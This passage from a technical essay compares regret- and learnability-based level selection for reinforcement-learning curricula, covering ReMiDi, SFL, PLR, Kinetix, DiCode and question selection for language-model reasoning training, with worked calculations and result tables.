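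An agent that solves every ordinary maze and one that solves none both have a maximum regret of 1.0, so they are equally good under the minimax regret criterion. Dennis and colleagues' guarantee that minimax regret policies succeed on every solvable level doesn't apply here, because no single policy can always turn the correct way in both T-mazes.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues separate the two kinds of regret with an identity. If G(π) is a policy's average regret over a mix of levels and V(π) is its average return, then

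$$G(\pi)=\Big(\max_{\pi'}V(\pi')-V(\pi)\Big)+\min_{\pi'}G(\pi').$$

The term in brackets is the shortfall from the best single policy, and training could in principle remove it. The last term is irreducible. In an even mix of the two T-mazes, every policy has an average return of 0, so the shortfall is 0 and the whole regret of 1.0 is irreducible.

Learnability doesn't solve this example either. An agent that flips a coin succeeds half the time in each T-maze, which gives the maximum learnability of 0.25.

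### A remedy for stagnation

Beukman and colleagues propose solving the minimax regret game in rounds. After the first round, they fix the agent's behaviour in every situation that can arise on the levels the chooser picked. The chooser then picks from the remaining levels, and the agent minimises its maximum regret on those without changing the fixed behaviour. This repeats until the chooser has picked every level. In the example, the agent settles on the coin flip in T-mazes during the first round. In the second, it trains on ordinary mazes, where it can reduce its regret from 0.9 to 0.

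They prove that each round preserves the original limit on maximum regret and never raises the maximum on the levels still to be picked. Minimising maximum regret afresh at each point in an episode would be simpler, but it would break this guarantee. Suppose the agent gets a hint about which of two levels it is on, the hint is right 99% of the time, and the agent must then bet $100 on the answer. If it follows the hint, it wins $98 on average, for a regret of $2. But both levels are still possible after the hint, and minimax regret ignores how unlikely one of them is, so an agent that minimised it afresh would flip a coin, for a regret of $100.

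Beukman and colleagues' algorithm, ReMiDi, runs robust PLR for a set number of rounds, then starts a new buffer that rejects levels that look exactly like earlier ones to the agent. The agent keeps a single policy but trains only on the parts of episodes that it can tell apart from earlier levels. This requires knowing which observations the earlier levels could have produced. The researchers could compute this exactly in their test environments, but other environments might require a learned model.

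Both ReMiDi and ordinary robust PLR received the exact regret, or a close substitute in the robot tests, so poor value estimates can't explain the difference between them. When half of the newly generated levels were T-mazes, robust PLR trained almost entirely on T-mazes and did poorly on ordinary test mazes, while ReMiDi did better. In another experiment, half of the new mazes blanked out the agent's observations. Robust PLR trained almost entirely on those mazes but still solved many of the test mazes, so stagnation doesn't always lead to poor test performance.

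The third test was a game with 64 levers, one of them correct. On some levels the agent sees which one, and the reward is 1 for a correct pull and −1 for a wrong one. On the others the answer is hidden, and the rewards are 10 and −10. Guessing there gives an average return of about −9.7 and a regret of 19.7, while regret with a visible answer can't exceed 2. Robust PLR trained almost entirely on hidden-answer levels and failed when the answer was visible, whereas ReMiDi always chose correctly on those levels. Sampling by learnability would probably have worked here, because a guess among 64 levers has a learnability of only about 0.015, and visible-answer levels would exceed that as soon as the agent began to use the answer.

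The last test used simulated walking robots. Some levels asked the robot to walk despite disturbances, and others asked it to guess an arbitrary action for a reward of 10,000 or −10,000. These are the average returns for walking without disturbances, over ten seeds:

| Robot | Robust PLR | Selecting the lowest return | ReMiDi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | −50 | −49 | 257 |
| Half-Cheetah | −19 | −16 | 321 |
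| Hopper | 67 | 86 | 193 |
| Walker | 126 | 148 | 344 |

Beukman and colleagues deliberately built these tests to contain irreducible regret. They acknowledge that stagnation has not been a major problem in many earlier benchmarks, partly because a single policy can often do well on every level and partly because existing methods estimate regret imperfectly. I wouldn't rely on the second reason. In a T-maze, once the agent has guessed correctly, its best return is 1 and an accurate value function predicts 0, so MaxMC stays at 1 however long the agent trains.

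### Hidden rules and shuffled potions

Nobody appears to have measured irreducible regret in XLand-MiniGrid or Craftax, so how much it matters there is a matter of inference.

Most XLand-MiniGrid rulesets probably have some irreducible regret, because even an ideal agent has to discover rules that a policy made for one ruleset would already know. The irreducible regret is 0.1 if this takes one attempt out of ten, and 0.4 if it takes four, as it might on a ruleset with several distractors. A sampler that used exact regret might eventually favour the most confusing rulesets over ones where the agent could still improve.

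The agents in the published experiments were probably far from that point. Even those trained with SFL failed at least three quarters of the time on average, and most of those failures were probably avoidable. PLR's buffer also drifted toward rulesets with fewer rules, which isn't what I would expect if it were collecting the most confusing ones. But PLR ranked rulesets by MaxMC, so this is weak evidence about exact regret.

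Craftax shuffles the effects of its potions between games, so the agent can learn what an unfamiliar potion does only by drinking it. A bad guess loses little reward unless it kills the player. The unseen map probably matters more, since a policy made for one level could go straight to the iron and the ladders. But every Craftax level has these uncertainties, and stagnation requires some levels to have much more irreducible regret than others. Agents that earn 27 of 226 points also still have a lot to learn on every level.

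Exact regret could cause a different problem in Craftax. If a perfect player would earn about 226 points on every level, an agent that averages 15 points on one level and 35 on another has regrets of 211 and 191. Ranking levels by regret would then mean ranking them by lowest return, and the chooser would more often select worlds where the agent dies early. Those worlds may be poor places to learn the later parts of the game.

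### Levels the agent almost never solves

Suppose a level pays 1 for success and 0 for failure, with no discounting. If it is solvable, the best possible return is 1. With a success rate of p,

$$\text{regret}=1-p,\qquad \text{learnability}=p(1-p)=p\times\text{regret}.$$

Learnability is therefore regret multiplied by p, the chance that an attempt succeeds. The difference between the two is (1 − p)², which grows as p falls. At p = 0.95, regret is 0.05 and learnability is 0.0475. At p = 0.01, regret is 0.99 and learnability is 0.0099, a hundred times smaller.

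When the agent's success rate p on a level is above 0.5, both scores fall as p rises, so they rank those levels in the same order, but they rank levels with p below 0.5 in opposite orders. The choice between the scores therefore matters most when the agent fails more than half the time on many levels, as in XLand-MiniGrid.

The argument for learnability is that an agent needs some successes to learn from. But learnability overlooks levels the agent has not solved yet, which is the argument for using regret instead. *Solving Parameter-Robust Avoid Problems with Unknown Feasibility using Reinforcement Learning* (2026) raises this objection because some of those levels are difficult but possible. In practice, MaxMC and MNA (the newer estimate from Mead and colleagues) share this weakness because they also give low or zero scores to levels the agent has never solved. An earlier method, FARR,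 avoids it by training a separate agent to find the best policy for each level it scores, which requires a lot of computation if the task takes long to learn.

### Changing the shape of the score

Rutherford and colleagues tested several alternatives to learnability within SFL. All of them give a score of 0 to levels the agent always or never solves, and they differ only in how they rank the rest:

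| Score for partly solved levels | JaxNav | XLand-MiniGrid |
|---|---|---|
| Learnability, highest at p = 0.5 | reference | reference |
| Close to regret, highest for rarely solved levels | about the same as learnability | struggled |
| Equal for all | worse than learnability, better than the UED baselines | worse than learnability, better than PLR |
| Highest for nearly mastered levels | significantly worse than learnability | closest to learnability |

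The paper plots these results but prints no scores, so the sizes of the gaps are hard to state.

Scores that favour hard levels do better in JaxNav, while those that favour easy levels do better in XLand-MiniGrid. The agents' ability may explain the difference. A JaxNav agent eventually solves almost every map, so practice on the few it usually fails is valuable. An XLand-MiniGrid agent fails most rulesets and probably benefits more from practising on ones it can already solve fairly often.

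Noise in the estimated success rates may also have hurt the score close to regret. In XLand-MiniGrid, SFL estimates p from about ten attempts, and a ruleset with exactly one success would get a score near 0.9, the highest possible. This happens 32% of the time if the true success rate is 5%, but only 1% of the time if it is 50%. The buffer could therefore fill with rulesets that the agent solved once by luck.

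Exact regret might do even worse in XLand-MiniGrid. Rulesets the agent never solves would get the highest scores and could fill the buffer, as impossible maps could in JaxNav. The agent would then get almost no reward to learn from.

Equal weighting beat the UED baselines in both environments, so a good part of SFL's advantage comes just from leaving out levels the agent always or never solves. That part of the advantage doesn't depend on whether regret or learnability is the better target.

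Rutherford and colleagues also moved the peak of the score in JaxNav. Results were best with the peak at a success rate of 0.6, declined slightly as it moved higher, and were poor at 0.99. The exact form of p(1 − p) therefore doesn't seem essential.

### Where exact regret works

The best evidence for regret comes from Minigrid, where a program can calculate the best possible return by finding the shortest route to the goal. Monette and colleagues used exact regret in NCC, their method that learns a probability for each level. This version had much better worst-case success than any other method they tested, including SFL and NCC with learnability.

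The two versions of NCC can be compared fairly directly because they used the same PPO settings and both took about 62 minutes, although their settings for updating the level probabilities differed. SFL is harder to compare because it used a quarter of NCC's learning rate and finished in 28 minutes on a different type of GPU. Monette and colleagues suggest that regret may produce more robust agents because it gives the agent and the chooser opposing goals.

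Monette and colleagues tried exact regret in place of MaxMC for PLR in the same environment, saw no gain, and kept MaxMC for the comparison. NCC's success may therefore depend on combining exact regret with its way of setting probabilities. The result also complicates the explanation based on poor estimates, since MNA improved PLR's results in Minigrid but may not have done so because it is closer to true regret.

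Minigrid has some irreducible regret, since the agent has to explore mazes it can't fully see. Suppose the shortest route takes 4% of the allowed time and a sensible search takes 20%. The rewards are 0.96 and 0.82, so exploration accounts for 0.14 of regret. A maze that the agent never solves has a regret of 0.96, so a sampler that used exact regret would still prioritize the mazes the agent fails to solve.

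Exact regret's other success was in single-agent JaxNav, where the oracle, which sampled only solvable maps, matched SFL. In both environments, agents end up solving nearly all solvable random levels, and the few they still fail determine worst-case success. Regret seems a good target under these conditions. The evidence against it comes from XLand-MiniGrid, where agents fail most of the time, and from tests built around information the agent can't see. Craftax agents are also far from mastering their environment, but nobody has yet trained them with exact regret.

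## What the results imply for larger environment spaces

Researchers would like to train agents on far more varied levels than Craftax worlds or XLand-MiniGrid rulesets, such as every puzzle a physics engine can represent. As a space grows, a larger share of its random levels may be useless for training. Selecting levels would then help more, but it would also take more compute, because more levels have to be tried to find a useful one.

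### What SFL spends on choosing levels

SFL measures learnability by letting the agent play, so its settings determine how many simulator steps each selection takes:

| Environment | Steps to select levels | Training steps before the next selection | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-agent JaxNav | 5,000 × 2,000 = 10 million | 50 × 256 × 512 = 6.6 million | 1.5 |
| Minigrid | 25,000 × 2,000 = 50 million | 100 × 256 × 256 = 6.6 million | 7.6 |
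| XLand-MiniGrid | 40,000 × 5,070 = 203 million | 4 × 128 × 8,192 × 32 = 134 million | 1.5 |
| Kinetix | 12,288 × 512 = 6.3 million | 128 × 2,048 × 256 = 67 million | 0.09 |

The XLand-MiniGrid figure assumes that each of the four rounds between selections is 128 PPO updates. In the first three environments, SFL uses more steps to choose levels than to train. The ratio of selection steps to training steps is much lower in Kinetix, a large space of physics puzzles, because SFL plays each candidate for only 512 steps and trains for about ten times as many steps between selections as in JaxNav or Minigrid.

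Selection steps need no gradients, so they run quickly in JAX. In the Minigrid iteration that Rutherford and colleagues timed, selection ran at about 23 million steps a second and training at about 190,000, so a selection step took less than a hundredth as long as a training step.

With a slow simulator, a step used to select levels takes nearly as long as a training step. Suppose JaxNav ran at 1,000 steps a second in total. The 295 million training steps of a full run would take about three and a half days, and the 45 selections would add more than five days. SFL would then have to beat a uniform sampler that trained for two and a half times as long.

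Rutherford and colleagues suggest that learned world models, networks trained to predict how an environment responds, could supply extra steps when real ones are scarce, as with a physical robot. But every predicted step requires a pass through a network, and the measured success rate is only as accurate as the model. If the model sometimes predicts that the robot can drive through a wall, an impossible map can look learnable.

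### When useful levels are rare

SFL and PLR can only choose among levels the generator produces. Rutherford and colleagues warn that in a vast space, random generation may rarely produce a valid level.

A simple calculation shows how quickly the search grows. Suppose SFL needs 100 useful levels for its buffer, as in JaxNav, and can recognise them perfectly after 2,000 steps on each. It then trains for 6.6 million steps and starts again. If selection steps and training steps cost the same, the useful share of all steps is as follows:

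| Useful levels | Draws needed for 100 | Selection steps | Useful share with selection | Useful share with uniform sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 in 10 | 111 | 0.2 million | 97% | 90% |
| 1 in 10 | 1,000 | 2 million | 77% | 10% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 100,000 | 200 million | 3% | 0.1% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10 million | 20 billion | 0.03% | 0.001% |

The relative advantage of selection rises from almost nothing in the first row to about thirtyfold in the last, but there more than 99.9% of the steps go into searching. The search's 20 billion steps would take about 15 minutes at the speed of the Minigrid selection, but 231 days at 1,000 steps a second. SFL would have to repeat the search after every 6.6 million training steps.

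SFL draws a fixed number of levels and keeps the best, even if none are useful. With 5,000 draws, JaxNav's buffer can fill with useful levels if at least one level in 50 is useful. If only one in 100,000 is useful, the draws have about a 5% chance of containing any. SFL would then need about 300,000 draws for a 95% chance of finding at least one, compared with 29 draws if one level in 10 were useful.

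Noise makes rare levels even harder to find. A level that the agent solves 5% of the time has about a 1% chance of looking highly learnable after ten attempts. If a tenth of all levels are like this, 10 million draws would produce about 10,000 false positives alongside the 100 real finds. Replaying the levels that looked highly learnable would remove most of the false positives with little extra computation, but SFL as published does not do this.

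PLR has an advantage here because it can keep a rare level once it has found one, whereas SFL discards its buffer at each selection. ACCEL also edits the levels it has found. Suppose a useful level needs five features, each of which appears independently in one out of 10 random levels. Only one in 100,000 random levels then has all five. A method that can add one feature at a time, with a one in 10 chance of success per try, needs only about 50 tries. This works only if the score rises with each added feature, so that the method can use it to choose which unfinished levels to keep.

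Liu and Chen (2026) use a similar idea in *Active Curriculum Refinement for Reinforcement Learning*, but their method, PATH, requires the designer to say which changes make a level harder. PATH moves from a level to a harder version once the agent's average return is high enough, and abandons the sequence if that takes too long. After exploring many sequences at random, it concentrates on those with high PVL. They report that PATH produced more robust agents than earlier regret-based methods, both in mazes and with a two-legged walker.

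Liu and Chen did not test PATH in Craftax or XLand-MiniGrid, so their results apply to these environments only indirectly. XLand-MiniGrid might suit the method, since adding a layer of rules below the goal usually makes a ruleset harder. In Craftax, it is less clear what would count as a harder version of a world.

### Kinetix: a space with many useless levels

*Kinetix* uses two-dimensional puzzles made of circles, polygons, joints and thrusters. The agent controls the motors and thrusters, and has to make a green shape touch a blue one without touching anything red. The same rules can describe a walking robot, a pinball table or a lunar lander, so the levels differ far more from one another than Craftax worlds do.

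The generator in *Kinetix* gives every level one green shape, one blue shape and at least one part the agent can control. It also rejects levels that are solved even if the agent does nothing. These checks can't establish whether the remaining levels are solvable, and *Kinetix* describes most random levels as either trivial or unsolvable.

Agents trained for five billion steps on random levels, and the test used 74 hand-designed levels in three sizes:

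- **PLR and ACCEL** did not significantly outperform uniform sampling on medium or large levels.
- **SFL** outperformed uniform sampling at all three sizes.
- **Uniform sampling** did so badly on large levels that its agents scored below one that acted at random.

The paper plots these results but doesn't state the solve rates. SFL's extra steps can't explain much of its lead, because selecting levels adds only about 9% to the training steps.

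PLR and ACCEL failed here under conditions that should have suited them. The test levels were hand-designed and good random levels were scarce, so neither of the main explanations for the Craftax result applies. The agent also sees the whole scene, so a limited view can't explain the bad value estimates. However, these were preliminary runs, and *Kinetix* lists only one configuration for each method, both using MaxMC, so better tuning might have helped.

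Further experiments on medium levels compared the contributions of the generator, the selection method and the network. Turning off the filter for trivial levels did not change SFL's results much, presumably because SFL gives those levels a score of zero anyway. Replacing SFL with uniform sampling made the results significantly worse. SFL with a simpler network outperformed uniform sampling with the better one, so the selection method mattered more than a sizeable change to the agent's network.

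But SFL's results also declined as levels grew, and its agents improved slowly and unevenly on large levels. *Kinetix* suggests that a larger share of random levels are unsolvable when the levels are large, which would leave SFL with fewer good ones to choose from.

This evidence isn't independent of the earlier results, because Matthews, Beukman and Foerster also worked on Craftax, and two of them on SFL.

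### Writing Craftax levels as code

*Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* introduces DiCode, a method in which a language model writes new Craftax levels as Python programs. A program can arrange the world, give the player starting equipment, and change rules such as how much damage an enemy does. It also sets a goal made up of Craftax achievements, so each episode ends in success or failure. DiCode can therefore use p(1 − p) without adapting it to graded rewards.

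DiCode produces a new level in four steps:

1. It picks a *parent* from an archive of earlier levels. The agent must succeed on the parent at least half the time, and on each of the levels already derived from it less than a quarter of the time. Among the eligible levels, those with higher learnability are more likely to be picked.
2. The language model reads a description of the parent and the agent's success rates on the parent and in normal Craftax. It then describes a new level.
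3. The model turns the description into code.
4. The agent plays the level briefly, and DiCode discards programs that crash.

DiCode always draws 20% of its training from normal Craftax worlds. The rest comes from new levels and archived ones, which it replays using PLR's formula with learnability as the score. Reaching a level's goal earns a bonus of at least twice the agent's recent average return in normal Craftax. Without the bonus, the agent would collect easy rewards and ignore the goal, and its low success rate would make the level seem too hard.

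The researchers trained each method for two billion steps with eight seeds and tested it on 1,024 new Craftax worlds. DiCode reached an average return of 48.6 points, about 21% of the maximum, compared with 41.6 for the best baseline. DiCode's agents entered the gnomish mines in 32% of episodes, compared with 9% for the best baseline. They defeated gnome warriors in 15% of episodes and gnome archers in 11%, while no baseline defeated either.

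The best baseline was uniform sampling with a fresh random world for every episode. PLR and SFL had the same type of network and the same step budget, and both did worse. SFL made fewer policy updates because its selection steps counted toward the budget. Even so, this is another Craftax experiment in which choosing among random worlds did not improve performance.

The researchers also removed parts of DiCode, using five seeds for each version:

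| Version | Average return |
|---|---|
| Full method, with a language model of 235 billion parameters | 48.6 |
| Parent levels picked at random | 46.4 |
| Language model of 30 billion parameters | 44.4 |
| Model sets only the goal, without changing the world or rules | 42.8 |
| Uniform sampling, for comparison | 41.6 |
| Model gets no parent level and no results from the agent | 41.1 |

When DiCode picked parents at random, it kept about 70% of its lead over uniform sampling, so most of the gain in average return didn't depend on picking parents by learnability. But agents trained this way defeated gnome warriors in only 0.6% of episodes and gnome archers in 0.1%. The choice of parent evidently mattered most for the rare skills deep in the game. This version probably still used learnability for replay, so it doesn't show how DiCode would perform without any selection.

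The version without feedback did no better than uniform sampling, even though the same large model generated its levels. A powerful generator was therefore not enough without feedback on what the agent could already do.

Like ACCEL's tile swaps, DiCode's early levels put useful materials within easy reach, but DiCode then removes them. In one example, it gave the agent resources and workstations for making iron armour, then wrote a version of the level without them once the agent was doing well. DiCode can also change the lower floors, which ACCEL's edits did not.

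The comparison with the baselines reflects more than level selection. DiCode also benefits from instructions about the game, hand-made starting levels and example programs, and the step budget doesn't count the language model's computation. Someone would have to write an interface for each new environment.

### Choosing questions for language models

Reasoning training for language models often uses reinforcement learning on questions with checkable answers. Each question corresponds to a level, and each generated answer is an episode that succeeds or fails. In *LILO*, Foster, Sims and colleagues (2025) compared training on questions selected by learnability with training on unselected questions.

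Before each update, LILO draws four times as many questions as it needs, generates eight answers to each, and keeps the quarter with the highest p(1 − p), where p is the share of correct answers. Foster and colleagues tested it with models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, three training algorithms and three sets of mathematics questions. Across the five comparisons, LILO raised final test accuracy by 1.6 to 2.7 percentage points and reached the baseline's best accuracy in 1.5 to 3.3 times fewer training steps.

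The time savings are smaller because generating the extra answers takes time. With PPO, sampling rose from 20 to 80 seconds per update, while training still took 200. On competition problems, LILO needed 2.5 times fewer updates and about half the total time. The overhead was only 2.5% with VinePPO, which already generates hundreds of answers per question.

Learnable questions became scarcer as training went on. On a set of school mathematics problems, the model eventually answered nearly 95% of the training questions correctly, and LILO could no longer find enough learnable ones in a pool four times the batch size. Doubling the pool fixed this. The useful share of a space can therefore shrink as the agent improves, even if the space doesn't grow.

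Foster and colleagues found plenty of questions with high learnability for a model that had already been through extensive reinforcement learning, but training on them improved its performance only slightly. They also found that keeping a fixed buffer of questions between selections, as SFL does with levels, led to severe overfitting.

*Goldilocks RL* (Mahrooghi, Lotfi and Abbe, 2026) uses a small second network to choose training questions, so the main model doesn't have to generate answers just to score them. The small network takes eight candidate questions and predicts how much the reward would vary across the main model's answers to each. Four times out of five, the main model trains on the question with the highest prediction, and otherwise it trains on a random one. The small network then learns from the results, so it can score questions that the main model has never attempted, which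 matters when there are millions of them.

The main model learns with GRPO, which generates a group of answers and compares each one's reward with the group's average. If all the answers are right or all are wrong, the model learns nothing from the question. For a group of G answers, the chance of this is

$$p^G+(1-p)^G.$$

With 16 answers, it is almost zero at p = 0.5, 44% at p = 0.05 and 85% at p = 0.01.

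Mahrooghi and colleagues compared their method with uniform sampling on eight GPUs, one of which had to run the small network. These are the final accuracies on held-out questions, in percent:

| Main model | Over 3 million questions: uniform | Goldilocks | About 50,000 questions: uniform | Goldilocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-1B | 16.0 | 20.0 | 21.2 | 23.1 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 41.0 | 44.6 | 21.5 | 22.3 |
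| Qwen3-4B | 54.0 | 56.7 | 31.3 | 31.6 |
| Phi-4-mini (4B) | 40.1 | 44.3 | 21.4 | 25.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 48.3 | 52.6 | 33.6 | 36.0 |

The average gain was 3.7 points on the large set and 2.0 on the small one. This difference is consistent with selection mattering more in larger spaces, but the sets also differ in content and the runs differ in length. In a check with four seeds, the gain for Qwen2.5-1.5B on the large set was about four points, well beyond the variation between runs.

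The comparison also included PCL, an earlier method that predicts the success rate itself and picks questions near a target difficulty. It did worse than uniform sampling for four of the five models on the large set and three of the five on the small one. With the 7B model, PCL kept the average success rate near one half but produced more groups in which all answers were right or all were wrong, since a mixture of very easy and very hard questions can also average one half. As with PLR's regret estimates, selecting by an unreliable prediction can give worse results than uniform sampling.

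*VCRL* (2025) also favours questions whose rewards vary most, and replays valuable ones from a memory bank. Foster and colleagues mention an earlier attempt to use PLR with language models that did not improve on ordinary PPO. Both LILO and Goldilocks have been tested mainly on mathematics and only on models of at most 7 billion parameters, so their gains may not carry over to much larger ones.

### Better selection or a better generator

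One reading of these results is that level selection becomes more important as environment spaces grow. Results from Kinetix and XLand-MiniGrid support this. In XLand-MiniGrid, random rulesets are often too hard, and selecting levels by learnability brought clear gains. The results for language models point the same way.

Most of the gains may also come from a well-designed generator. In Craftax, fresh random worlds have been hard to outperform, and NCC did better with a fixed buffer than with a changing one. DiCode made a larger difference by changing what the levels contained. Even with randomly chosen parents, it did much better than PLR or SFL did with ordinary worlds.

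The two readings are compatible if the benefit of selection depends on the share of levels that are learnable, since that share doesn't depend directly on the size of the space. Craftax can generate an enormous number of worlds, but they all require the same skills in the same order. If most of them are good for training, selection can improve little on uniform sampling. PLR and SFL can choose a world with iron near the start, but they can't let an agent practice fighting a gnome archer if it never gets far enough to meet one. Kinetix levels vary much more, and many are useless for training, so filtering them helps much more.

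A small survey would show which case applies. Ten attempts on each of 300 random levels are enough to tell whether about nine in ten are learnable or only one in ten. Uniform sampling is a sensible default if most levels are learnable, while selecting levels should help if few are and rollouts take little compute. If the survey finds no learnable levels, a better score for selecting them is unlikely to help much, and the effort should go into the generator or into ways of building harder levels from easier ones. The survey needs to be repeated during training because the share of learnable levels changes as the agent learns.
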